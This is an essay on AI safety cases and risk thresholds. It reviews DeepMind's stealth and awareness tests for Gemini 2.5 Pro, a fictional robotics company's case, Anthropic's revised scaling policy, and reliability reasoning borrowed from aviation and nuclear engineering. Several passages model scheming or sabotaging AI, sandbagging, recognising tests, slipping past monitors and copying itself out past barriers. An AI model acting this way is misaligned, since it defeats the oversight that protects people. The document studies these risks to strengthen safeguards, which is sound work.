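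To weigh this evidence, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They graded the answer in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The results moderately confirm that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly confirm the stronger claims that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

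A made-up example shows how little weak evidence of safety may reduce a reviewer's doubt. Suppose a harmless model would fail the tests 95% of the time, and a dangerous one would fail them 60% of the time because it performs best with tools that the tests leave out. A reviewer who initially saw a 20% chance that the model was dangerous would still see about a 14% chance after it failed. For that chance to fall to 0.1%, a harmless model would have to be about 250 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one.

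The third counter-case is that tests of a finished model may never be enough. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of AI safety cases generally. Engineers test aircraft engines against bird strikes, for instance, but an aircraft is safe because of many decisions throughout its design, and the absence of crashes during testing is only part of the evidence. DeepMind's reviewers would have liked evidence about how the company controls changes to the model, protects its testing software and responds to commercial pressure.

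### Open defeaters and missing levels of risk

The reviewers list 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already identified. Those ten include models acting faster than their overseers, companies weakening oversight to save money, sandbagging, and tests that are too hard or too specific to predict behaviour elsewhere. DeepMind had also acknowledged that it had few human results to compare with the model's and that they were noisy. The reviewers' additions include the possibility that the surrounding software supplies stealth or awareness, and a pass mark for the awareness tests that they consider arbitrary.

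DeepMind published ten objections to its own argument, which is good practice. But it then says the case should hold for the near future, without estimating how much risk the objections leave or explaining why that risk is acceptable. The reviewers infer that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risk. They want each unresolved objection to come with an estimate of the risk it leaves and a reason for accepting that risk.

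DeepMind gives no confidence assessment for the top-level claim either. The reviewers ask developers to at least indicate which parts of their case they consider weakest. They didn't calculate a confidence level themselves, because Assurance 2.0 reserves that step for arguments that are already logically sound. Their findings show that DeepMind's argument doesn't establish its conclusion, but the actual risk from Gemini 2.5 Pro could still be very small.

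The missing risk target makes the evidence hard to judge. A two-in-three chance that the stealth tests are realistic might be enough if the limit were loose and other safeguards were strong, but far too low if the limit were 1 in a million. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around 1 in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing behaviour alone. But that is the aviation figure for a single kind of failure per flight-hour, not a general rule. HSE's limit for an industrial accident that kills 50 people is 1 in 5,000 a year. DeepMind's tests would probably fall short of both standards, but by very different amounts.

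### Replacing "severe harm" with a number

Four months after the review, some of the same people tried to adapt DeepMind's case for a fictional company in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The company, RobotCorp, has robots that share workspaces with people, and it wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write its software. Its safety case replaces "severe harm" with "unacceptable harm", which means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The top-level claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm over the next three months.

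Under the new definition, DeepMind's argument could offer a customer little assurance, because a model that couldn't cause a billion-dollar disaster might still write code that makes a robot crush someone. DeepMind had also assumed its own oversight system, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. Barrett and colleagues conclude that what DeepMind presented as an inability argument was in effect a control argument.

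Because the upper-level limits are numerical, a reader can also check whether the parts of the case add up. RobotCorp allots half of its risk limit, or 1 in 20,000, to harm involving human malice. The other half covers mistakes and scheming, at 1 in 40,000 each. A scheming agent could cause harm through the robots' code or directly through the company's computer systems. The draft claims that the risk through the robots' code is below 1 in 40,000, which could use up the entire allowance for scheming, and describes the risk through the computer systems only as "acceptable". Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't set the shares for these two routes.

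The claim covers three months, so a company that renewed it every quarter would accept a risk of about 1 in 2,500 a year. The definition of harm covers the lifetime of the robots, so it includes injuries that code written during those three months could cause years later.

RobotCorp originally required a "very low" risk of physical harm and losses below $10 million, but the study doesn't explain how "very low" became 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues list the lack of both a derivation and a confidence assessment as an open defeater of moderate severity. Stating a number therefore fixes one of the problems the reviewers found in DeepMind's case, but two others remain.

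The number did not improve the evidence either. DeepMind's inability argument was still one of the case's three lines of support, and Barrett and colleagues repeat the earlier finding that the tests only weakly confirm the stronger claims. They expect to remove that argument from any future version, and they think inability arguments will soon stop working for the most capable models. They cite the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign of growing stealth and awareness.

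The other two lines of support are physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. For the code checks, the study assumes an adversary who programs at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread a harmful change over many small contributions. RobotCorp would plant such changes deliberately and count how many its staff and tools caught. The study calls the proportion they must catch E and says the risk limit should determine its value, but doesn't calculate it. Suppose the agent made one sabotage attempt in the three months. To keep the risk through the robots' code below 1 in 40,000, the code checks and physical limits together would have to stop all but 1 in 40,000 such attempts. If the physical limits stopped 99% of harmful code, the checks would have to catch 99.75% of the harmful code the agent wrote.

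Nobody has gathered this evidence, since the company is imaginary. In the exercise, its absence led RobotCorp's managers to consider whether to pay for developing and testing the controls, instead of whether to deploy the agent.

### Words or numbers?

Anthropic's reports on its own models also put the level of risk into words. Its pilot report on sabotage, published in 2025, concerned Claude Opus 4 and the risk that the model would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The three cases compare as follows:

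| Case | Harm | Level claimed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Severe harm", undefined | "Could not", or "almost certainly incapable" | 16 tests of stealth and awareness |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Actions contributing to a later catastrophe | "Very low, but not completely negligible" | Assessments of the model's goals and abilities, plus safeguards |
| RobotCorp (fictional) | Loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty | Below 1 in 10,000 over three months | Mostly not yet gathered |

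The only numerical claim is the fictional one, which also has the least evidence behind it.

A risk level stated in words is easier to accept than a numerical one because readers can supply their own number. They may then agree on the phrase but disagree about the risk, as with the "fair chance" of success predicted before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

Ratings in words can also make it unclear how much a risk has changed. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" in July 2026 and that from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" in September. A company that wanted only to reassure people would be unlikely to report a worse rating, so the change has some value as a warning. But the size of the increase depends on the range each word covers. If "very low" meant below 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant between that and 1 in 1,000, the risk might have risen more than tenfold or only slightly.

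A verbal risk claim is harder to refute than a numerical one, even when critics can find flaws in the reasoning behind it. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argued, without using a probability, that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. But they could not show that this flaw pushed the risk over a limit, because DeepMind had stated neither the risk nor the limit. A developer in that position can accept nearly every criticism and still call the risk low. If it had claimed a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a critic showed that one neglected route alone carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, it would have to withdraw the claim or dispute the critic's figure.

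Numerical risk estimates could also be checked against how often the harms occur, at least for smaller harms, though nobody would want to wait for a record of catastrophes. If a company made 100 separate claims that a risk was below 1 in 100 and five of the harms occurred, its estimates would almost certainly have been too low. The same five incidents would be much weaker evidence against 100 claims of "low risk".

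The main argument against numbers is that they would be guesses. Goemans and colleagues left the risk level undefined in their template partly to avoid a false appearance of rigour, and RobotCorp's figure of 1 in 10,000 shows this danger is real. Even the reviewers who criticised DeepMind for not quantifying its residual risk graded its evidence in words. They said numerical likelihoods would be highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was over whether the tests measured the right thing.

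That is a good reason not to report a risk of 0.037%, but a weak reason to report only "very low". A developer that thinks the risk is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 can publish that range and explain why it is so wide. A reviewer with a limit of 1 in 1,000 would then know that the developer's evidence isn't enough to determine whether the model meets that limit.

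## Can the case be made easier without accepting more risk?

A developer that can't support the claim its threshold requires can sometimes make the case without loosening the threshold. It can change how people use the system, or what surrounds it, so that a weaker claim about the system is enough to keep the total risk below the threshold. It may also find a better way to argue for the original claim.

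### Using the system less

Suppose the total chance of a catastrophic failure must stay below 1%. Each use can then carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000 if the system will handle 1,000 uses, or about 1 in 1,000 if it will handle only 10. Supporting the stricter limit with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tests without a failure, while the looser one takes about 3,000.

A shorter permission has the same effect, but only if the regulator also limits the total risk across successive permissions. A company that received a hundred in a row, each covering ten uses and carrying a 1% risk, would run a total risk of about 63%.

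All this assumes that harm grows with the number of uses, which is roughly true of a chatbot that occasionally gives bad medical advice, but not of a model that could cause irreversible harm in a single failure. A model that copied itself to outside computers on its third permitted use could then run there a million times, and anyone who stole the model would also ignore the cap on uses. The uses may not be independent chances of failure either. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is scheming and would act at the first good opportunity. If ten uses gave it that opportunity, the risk would be about 2% whether the company allowed ten uses or a thousand. Irreversible harm may also call for a much lower risk threshold. If the total risk had to stay below 1 in a million, even ten uses would require about 30 million tests.

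Restricting access works better against misuse, because a company that serves only vetted hospitals excludes most people who would want to build a weapon.

### Extending permission in steps

A developer of self-driving cars might start with a few cars in one town and use their record to justify a larger fleet. How fast the fleet can grow depends on what the assessor believed at the start. If the assessor started from ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini's formula implies that a step with a 1% risk of failure can add only about 1% to the experience so far, so 3,000 tests without a failure justify 30 uses. Doubling the experience would take 69 such steps, with only a 50% chance of completing them all without a failure. Small steps therefore don't keep the total risk low unless the assessor has some other reason to think the system is safe.

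The total number of accidents can stay low if engineers repair each fault after it appears. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, compares what testing can show about airliner software with the actual accident record. Testing might show that a critical software system fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. With 100 such systems per aircraft and 50 million flight-hours a year, that bound would allow about 500,000 fatal accidents a year, but the actual number was around 40 from all causes.

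Bishop's model has three quantities: the number of dangerous faults N, the chance p_fix that engineers find and correctly repair a fault after it causes a failure, and the chance p_acc that a failure leads to an accident despite the pilots and back-up systems. A fault causes 1/p_fix failures on average before someone removes it, so

expected accidents over the fleet's lifetime ≤ N × p_acc ÷ p_fix.

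In his example, the software has one dangerous fault, each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a successful repair, and 1 failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The fleet then suffers at most 10 failures and 0.01 accidents on average, no matter how many aircraft fly or for how long. These limits don't depend on the failure rate, provided that airlines ground the fleet after each failure until engineers have attempted a repair. If the aircraft keep flying during a three-month repair, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.021.

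Bishop calculates an average of 1.3 accidents per billion hours over five years of sales, close to aviation's limit of 1. He seems to have doubled the fleet's flying hours by mistake, and his formula gives about 2.7. Either figure is far below the 100 per billion hours he gets without repairs.

Early passengers don't benefit from that average, because they could face the full 100 per billion hours until the fault appears and engineers remove it. Bishop acknowledges this, and also that regulators and safety standards don't currently accept the argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, the software would still have about a 98% chance of never causing an accident.

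Some of this applies to AI. Copies of a model share its flaws, but a company that runs all the copies can repair or suspend them together. It can't do that once people have downloaded the model. The argument suits failures that people notice and survive. If every failure is a catastrophe, p_acc is 1, and even perfect repairs leave one expected catastrophe per fault.

The other quantities look worse for AI too. Suppose a model has 1,000 exploitable flaws, 1 failure in 10,000 does serious harm, and each failure has only a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a repair because users report so few. The bound is then 1,000 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.01, or 10 serious incidents. Bishop also assumes that repairs add no new faults, which is doubtful when the repair is retraining.

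Delayed harm weakens any scheme that grants permission in steps. If a misuse takes two years to cause visible damage and the company renews its permission every three months, it will have renewed eight times before the first step produces any evidence. By then it will probably have replaced the model, and the old model's record may be weak evidence about the new one.

### Adding a separate safeguard

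According to Bloomfield and colleagues, doubts about the quality of the development process weakened the claim for Sizewell B's protection software from 1 failure in 10,000 demands to 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). But a hard-wired secondary system could also shut down the reactor. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997) gives the requirements as 10⁻³ for the software-based system and 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired one. The product is 10⁻⁷, the figure that Littlewood and Strigini give for the protection system as a whole.

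Splitting the requirement greatly reduced the testing needed. Each simulated demand on the software took about five minutes, so supporting 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes about 16 days and supporting 10⁻⁴ about 160 days. Testing a single system to 10⁻⁷ would take about 440 years.

Accepting the weaker claim of 10⁻⁴ for the secondary system raised the calculated chance of both systems failing on the same demand from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷. A plant can allow such an increase without loosening its overall limit only if its total risk was already far enough below that limit. British inspectors check this with a sensitivity analysis, which varies the assumed reliability of the software to find the lowest value at which the plant still meets its risk goals.

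The secondary system also didn't cover every fault. A minister told the British Parliament that the software-based system would protect against all faults and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). That can be a sensible division. Suppose a common fault occurs once a year and both systems guard against it, while a rare fault occurs once in 10,000 years and only the software-based system guards against it. Each fault then contributes 10⁻⁷ a year to the risk.

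Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the systems fail independently. If 1 in 100 software failures had a cause that also disabled the secondary system, both would fail together about once in 100,000 demands, a hundred times the calculated rate. The Advisory Committee calls claims of extreme reliability "not believable" when they rest on complete independence between two software systems. It says a very simple back-up, possibly hard-wired, may sometimes be necessary. Sizewell B had a hard-wired back-up, but The Independent reported before the plant opened that some of the government's advisers doubted it would be enough.

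An AI developer that uses a second copy of a model to monitor the first has a similar problem, because both copies may overlook the same thing. The committee advised against using neural networks in high-integrity systems because people could not easily validate their output. That advice is from 1997, and AI monitors may now be the only ones fast enough to read everything a model writes, but it is still a good reason to add safeguards that don't depend on AI, such as a network connection that physically can't send data out.

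A scheming model would also differ from a reactor fault because it might look for a weak point. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model attempts sabotage, its monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and the remaining safeguards fail 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the model can recognise which attempts the monitor misses, the monitor contributes nothing and the risk is 1 in 100. The developer therefore needs to know the monitor's miss rate against a model that is trying to evade it.

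Delayed harm is less of a problem here than with stepwise permission, because a developer can test safeguards by staging attacks instead of waiting for damage. But the developer has to repeat those tests when it releases a more capable model.

### Supporting one claim in two ways

A second safeguard lowers the risk itself, whereas a second argument leg may reduce the doubt about a claim without changing the system. At Sizewell B, one such leg was based on the development process and another on direct analysis of the software.

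Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, work out how much a second leg can add. Suppose a set of tests would support a claim with 90% confidence if the tests' assumptions were true, but there is a 10% chance that they are false, perhaps because the tests don't resemble real use. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, confidence is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Now add a second set of tests with the same figures but different assumptions. If r is the chance that both sets of assumptions are false,

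confidence in the claim ≥ 0.9 × (1 − r).

They also consider combining tests with a mathematical proof that the software has no faults. The proof makes the claim certain if engineers have written down the requirements correctly, and there is again a 10% chance that they haven't. Their formulas give these minimum levels of confidence:

| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Two sets of tests | Tests and a proof |
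|---|---|---|
| 10% (doubts fully shared) | 81% | 90% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 1% (doubts independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |

In the top row, the two legs together give no more confidence than the stronger one alone. With two sets of tests, confidence can't exceed 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs are no more convincing than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, confidence would be 97.2% with independent doubts, but they say that assuming such certainty may be unrealistically optimistic.

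They expect the doubts about the tests and the proof to be partly shared. If engineers discover that their tests didn't resemble real use, they have probably misunderstood something about the system, and the same misunderstanding may have affected the requirements behind the proof. Even physicists, who routinely check each other's work, were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measurements such as the speed of light.

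The legs of an argument can also fail one at a time. A single dangerous failure during testing would refute a proof that the software has no dangerous faults, leaving only the test evidence. The tests could still support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 demands with 99% confidence, if the software had also handled 6,635 demands correctly.

For AI, two sets of behavioural tests are probably closer to the top row than the bottom one, because a model that recognises tests could defeat both. DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness had this weakness. A better second leg would be an argument that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried, since that doesn't depend on honest behaviour in tests. The argument might also still hold after some updates to the model, whereas the developer would have to repeat the behavioural tests after each one. Both legs can be completed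 without waiting for delayed harm, but both could omit the same slow route to it.

### Arguing that the fault isn't there

Most reliability claims become harder to support as a system is used more. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) gives the failure probabilities that would make an assessor 99% confident of no failures over a system's lifetime. The probability of failure per demand can be at most 1 in 10,000 if the lifetime is 100 demands, and at most 1 in a million if it is 10,000 demands. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its specified environment, can be at least 99% confident of no failures over any number of demands.

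Developers may already have some of the evidence for this kind of claim. Littlewood and Strigini point out that good development practices aim to prevent and remove faults, so they are evidence that software may be perfect, not that it fails at some particular low rate. But the Advisory Committee thinks nobody can sustain a claim of complete perfection even for fairly modest programs, and Sizewell B's protection software had about 100,000 lines of code. One reason for the committee's doubt is that many serious faults come from misunderstanding what the software has to do.

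A simple back-up is a better candidate. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex system A and a back-up B that is simple enough to be possibly perfect. If the two probabilities on the right are known,

chance that both fail on a demand ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect).

This multiplication holds even if the two systems don't fail independently, because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B has a flaw, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Reaching 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) with the same A would require 99.99% confidence that B is perfect. In practice the assessor is unsure of both probabilities, and whatever makes one look worse may make the other look worse too.

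A developer might argue only that a large language model lacks one particular ability. If the model can't help design a pathogen, asking it a billion times won't change that. A 1% chance that this claim is wrong then adds at most one percentage point to the risk for the whole deployment, even if the harm would take years to appear. That chance still has to fit within the threshold, and the claim holds only for that model in that setting. New tools, retraining or better prompts might supply the missing ability. Conventional software can also fail when its setting changes. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which never had to handle such high accelerations.

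Littlewood and Rushby's bound seems most useful for a simple barrier around an AI system. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model tries to copy itself to an outside computer and a 2% chance that the barrier has any flaw that would let the model through. If those chances are independent, the risk that the model copies itself out is at most 0.1%, even if it can find every flaw. They might not be independent if the same careless team trained the model and built the barrier, or if the model wrote the barrier's software.

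## What is lost by accepting a looser threshold?

Suppose a company has set a limit of 1% on the risk of catastrophe from a model, but the best safety case it can make shows only that the risk is below 5%. If the company raises the limit to 5%, the safety case succeeds, but the model is as dangerous as before.

### The case for a limit that companies can meet

A limit that nobody can meet may give a company little guidance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, describes this problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The earlier policy matched levels of model ability with sets of safeguards, one of which had to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky credits the policy with making the company's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). Many teams had to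 cooperate on filters, customer exemptions and agreements with partners, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

The next sets of safeguards would probably have had to withstand state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something about as drastic. The earlier urgency disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

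This is one insider's account, and he had pushed for the change, but it suggests that people get more done when targets are attainable. Still, a company can adopt an attainable target without calling the remaining risk acceptable. It could aim for 5% this year while saying publicly that only 1% is acceptable. Anthropic's new policy similarly separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low.

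Competition gives companies another reason to accept more risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The researcher who proposed the 0.25% budget largely agrees. A notably more responsible company could use its powerful but unproven AI to reduce the danger from other companies' AI.

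Whether the company lowers the total risk by continuing depends on how much danger it removes. Suppose its competitors would create a 20% risk of catastrophe if it stopped, and that it adds an independent 3% risk if it continues. The total falls to about 18% if its work cuts the competitors' risk to 15%, but rises to about 21% if its work cuts that risk only to 19%. To break even, the company has to cut the competitors' risk by about 2.5 percentage points.

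Every company can believe it is the responsible one, and the researcher expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way. The claim that a rival is more dangerous also needs evidence. In an online discussion of safety cases, the same researcher suggested that a risk of 1% to 5% might be worth taking if a war was imminent, but called that level horrifying. A commenter said that before anyone relied on that argument, they should have confirmed that the enemy was building the weapon and tried diplomacy and sabotage without success.

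Even a sound argument from competition shows only that going ahead is less dangerous than stopping. It doesn't make a 3% risk acceptable. The company could admit that it is over its limit and explain why it is continuing. Similarly, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

### Choosing the limit after seeing the estimate

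Suppose a company estimates the risks of three successive models at 0.8%, 3% and 7%, and each time raises its limit above the estimate, to 1%, 5% and 10%. All three safety cases succeed, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10.5% if the risks are independent. A 1% limit fixed beforehand would have stopped the second and third models. If the company always raises the limit above its estimate, the limit can't stop any model, and outsiders learn nothing from a model meeting it that they couldn't learn from the estimate.

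Koessler and colleagues favour fixing limits in advance for this reason. A company can do so even for marginal risk. It has to estimate the existing danger first, such as how often criminals attack power grids, but it can choose the permitted increase before anyone estimates what its model would add.

Karnofsky now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed, because AI changes quickly and staff who find a requirement unreasonable may satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose. This is a good objection to fixing a detailed list of safeguards years ahead, but a weaker one to fixing a maximum probability of catastrophe because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a risk threshold leaves companies free to find better or cheaper safeguards as the technology develops.

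A company can also have good reasons to loosen a limit later. At Sizewell B, regulators accepted a weaker claim about the software after reviewing the rest of the plant's safety case. One way to judge a proposed change is to ask whether its justification would still apply if the strict claim had been easy to support. New evidence that a model will save many lives would pass this test, but the company's failure to show that the risk was below 1% would not.

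Anthropic (2026) explains that the company could have defined its higher levels of safeguards so that compliance was easy, but decided that this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it kept its recommendations for the industry strict and dropped its own commitment to follow them regardless of what competitors do. This is more honest than redefining the standard, because outsiders can see the gap between what the company thinks is needed and what it promises, but it still loosened the constraint on the company's own decisions.

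A company can also lose trust by changing a limit. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees described the old policy as an explicit commitment and urged the commenter to hold the company to it. Karnofsky replies to such complaints that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments, but he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A limit fixed in advance restrains a company more if someone else has to approve any change, because otherwise the company can drop the limit when it no longer wants to keep it.

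### Does a strict limit encourage low estimates?

Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may be tempted to understate risk, and a strict threshold gives more companies a reason to do so. A company that estimates its risk at 3% would have to report one-twelfth of that to meet a 0.25% limit, but could report its real estimate under a 5% limit. Karnofsky reports that as Anthropic prepared for its more demanding safeguards, its risk assessment felt subject to "distortive pressures".

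Loosening the limit shifts the temptation to understate risk to companies with more dangerous systems. A company whose model carries an 8% risk could meet a 0.25% limit only by distorting its estimate enormously. Under a 5% limit, it would need to understate the risk by only three percentage points, which reviewers would find much harder to detect when honest estimates vary by a factor of ten. A looser limit therefore makes it easier for some companies to be honest, but it also makes it easier for others to get away with understating their risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may have to make their own estimates, which would help under either limit.

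### Are AI thresholds weaker than established practice?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations are weakening safety standards that other industries developed over decades. The paper is about military uses of general-purpose models, but Khlaaf and West expect the effects to spread because military and civilian safety standards influence each other.

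Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He developed his approach during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and West contrast this with the present, when competition with China is used to justify looser standards for AI.

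They also object to the order in which companies set risk limits and make safety cases. In established practice, people first decide how much risk to accept, then use a safety case to show that the system meets that limit. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set the target for how robust safeguards should be. If developers derive the target from the argument, nothing outside the argument can show that the target is too loose.

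Khlaaf and West find companies' claims too vague to check, since a promise that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe" gives no probability and doesn't define the term. They contrast such claims with safety integrity levels. A 5% limit on catastrophe would fall in the range of the weakest level, which permits a 1% to 10% chance of failure on demand. This comparison makes the 5% limit look stricter than it is, because a protective function can fail without causing a disaster, whereas the 5% is the chance of the disaster itself.

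Khlaaf and West cite the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza as an example of what weak standards permit. One algorithm used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Khlaaf and West also expect poorly tested models to weaken the armies that adopt them, since an adversary could tamper with the data used to train commercial models.

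Khlaaf and West's argument about who should decide is stronger than their claim that thresholds have fallen. Most AI companies have never published an acceptable probability of harm, so the two mainly document that limits are missing. They also blame talk of existential risk for encouraging looser standards, but some of the people most worried about extinction want much stricter ones. Collman and colleagues, for example, would not accept a 5% risk.

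A defender of looser limits could reply that nobody can support a claim as strict as aviation's for a large language model. Khlaaf and West insist that such models meet established limits like any other safety-critical system, which would rule them out wherever developers can't show that they do. That seems right for choosing military targets. It is harder to justify where a failure would do little harm, but established practice would usually set a looser limit there anyway.

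### False assurance

People may treat a successful safety case as proof that a system is safe, whatever risk threshold it used. Khlaaf and West worry that officials will approve risky military systems because companies have borrowed the vocabulary of established safety engineering. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics have said safety cases create false assurance in other industries too, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

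Stating the number prominently helps, because "the chance of catastrophe is below 5%" is much harder to mistake for "safe" than "the risk is acceptable." People who see one approval at a time may still underestimate the total risk if they forget that the risks of separate systems add up.

### Would a failed case stop a company?

These arguments assume that a company would obey its limit. The researcher who proposed the 0.25% budget doubted in January 2025 that AI companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year. Some companies probably would pause if their leaders and staff consistently put the risk above 50%. The researcher expects safety cases to encourage some investment in safeguards and some coordination between companies, but thinks these effects are small and that loosening the threshold to 5% wouldn't change them much.

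A failed safety case is also only weak evidence of danger. Suppose competent reviewers' estimates of a model's risk range from 1% to 15%. The company can't convince them all that the risk is below 5%, but nobody can convince the company that it is above 5% either. The company must therefore stop if it has to prove safety, but can continue if critics have to prove danger.

Anthropic has had this problem with biological weapons. It reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high, and a longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results. Karnofsky expects this period of uncertainty to last a long time and thinks that a company pausing alone during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

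Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing highly capable AI, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong safety argument.

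The change supports the view that companies won't let a strict threshold stop them for long. Anthropic expected the higher requirements to be very hard to meet on its own and removed the obligation before it took effect. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous.

But the same policy had already led Anthropic to build stronger defences against misuse, where the burden of complying was moderate. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. A threshold can therefore affect how much a company spends on safety even if it wouldn't make the company give up its competitive position. This suggests that a looser limit would change behaviour most where it made compliance feasible and the burden tolerable. A 5% limit might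 not do that if it still required security against the most capable states.

The researcher who proposed the 0.25% budget thinks some companies would hold back if someone caught a model in serious misbehaviour. A pause after such an incident would show that a company responds to clear signs of danger, but not that it would stop merely because it had failed to prove a model safe, as a safety case with a strict threshold requires.

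### Reporting the risk instead

If development will continue anyway, the same researcher would rather have companies analyse the risk than argue that it is acceptable. People who set out to write a safety case may start looking for reasons to believe the model is safe. They may also spend months on a test that would support the case if it went well but wouldn't change anyone's plans if it went badly. The researcher prefers tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safeguards work best.

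The researcher who described passing trust along a chain of AI systems also favours risk reports for now, because they take less work and are more politically feasible in the US than a requirement that could block a release. The researcher still finds safety cases useful for clear thinking, since working on them draws attention to failures too rare to appear in tests, such as one copy of a model turning hostile and persuading the others.

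Another AI safety researcher thinks the field concentrates too much on methods that would be a serious expense and inconvenience for companies. Company staff don't want to admit how little delay their employers would tolerate, because that would make the companies look reckless. Safety advocates outside the companies avoid discussing less burdensome measures because they fear making low standards respectable. As a result, both groups plan for more political will than they are likely to get.

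People who want to keep the burden of proof on developers answer that a report alone may change nothing. A company could publish an honest risk estimate of 5% and release the model the same day. If companies first had to show that the risk was acceptable, they would have a strong reason to pay for safety research. Some would introduce this requirement while models are still weak and the case is easy to make, so that the requirement is already normal when the case becomes hard. If nobody can make the case then, they would take that as a reason to do more research before building the system.

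Methods from older industries may not transfer to AI, because those industries mostly deal with accidents, whereas an AI system or its users might try to defeat the safeguards. This difference makes a convincing safety case harder to write, but it doesn't make the risk more acceptable. A regulator with wide freedom to decide what counts as an adequate case could also come under political pressure to approve a weak one. Specific rules would leave less room for this, as would a published numerical limit that the regulator couldn't quietly change.

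Risk reports and safety cases differ less if someone independent can act on the report. Under Starr's division of labour, experts estimate the risk and an accountable body decides whether to accept it. Anthropic's new policy provides for the first part through regular reports on the overall level of risk and, for some highly capable models, public reviews by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. The decision about whether the benefits justify the risk stays inside the company, with its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the argument relies heavily on what competitors are doing. The outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't stop a release.
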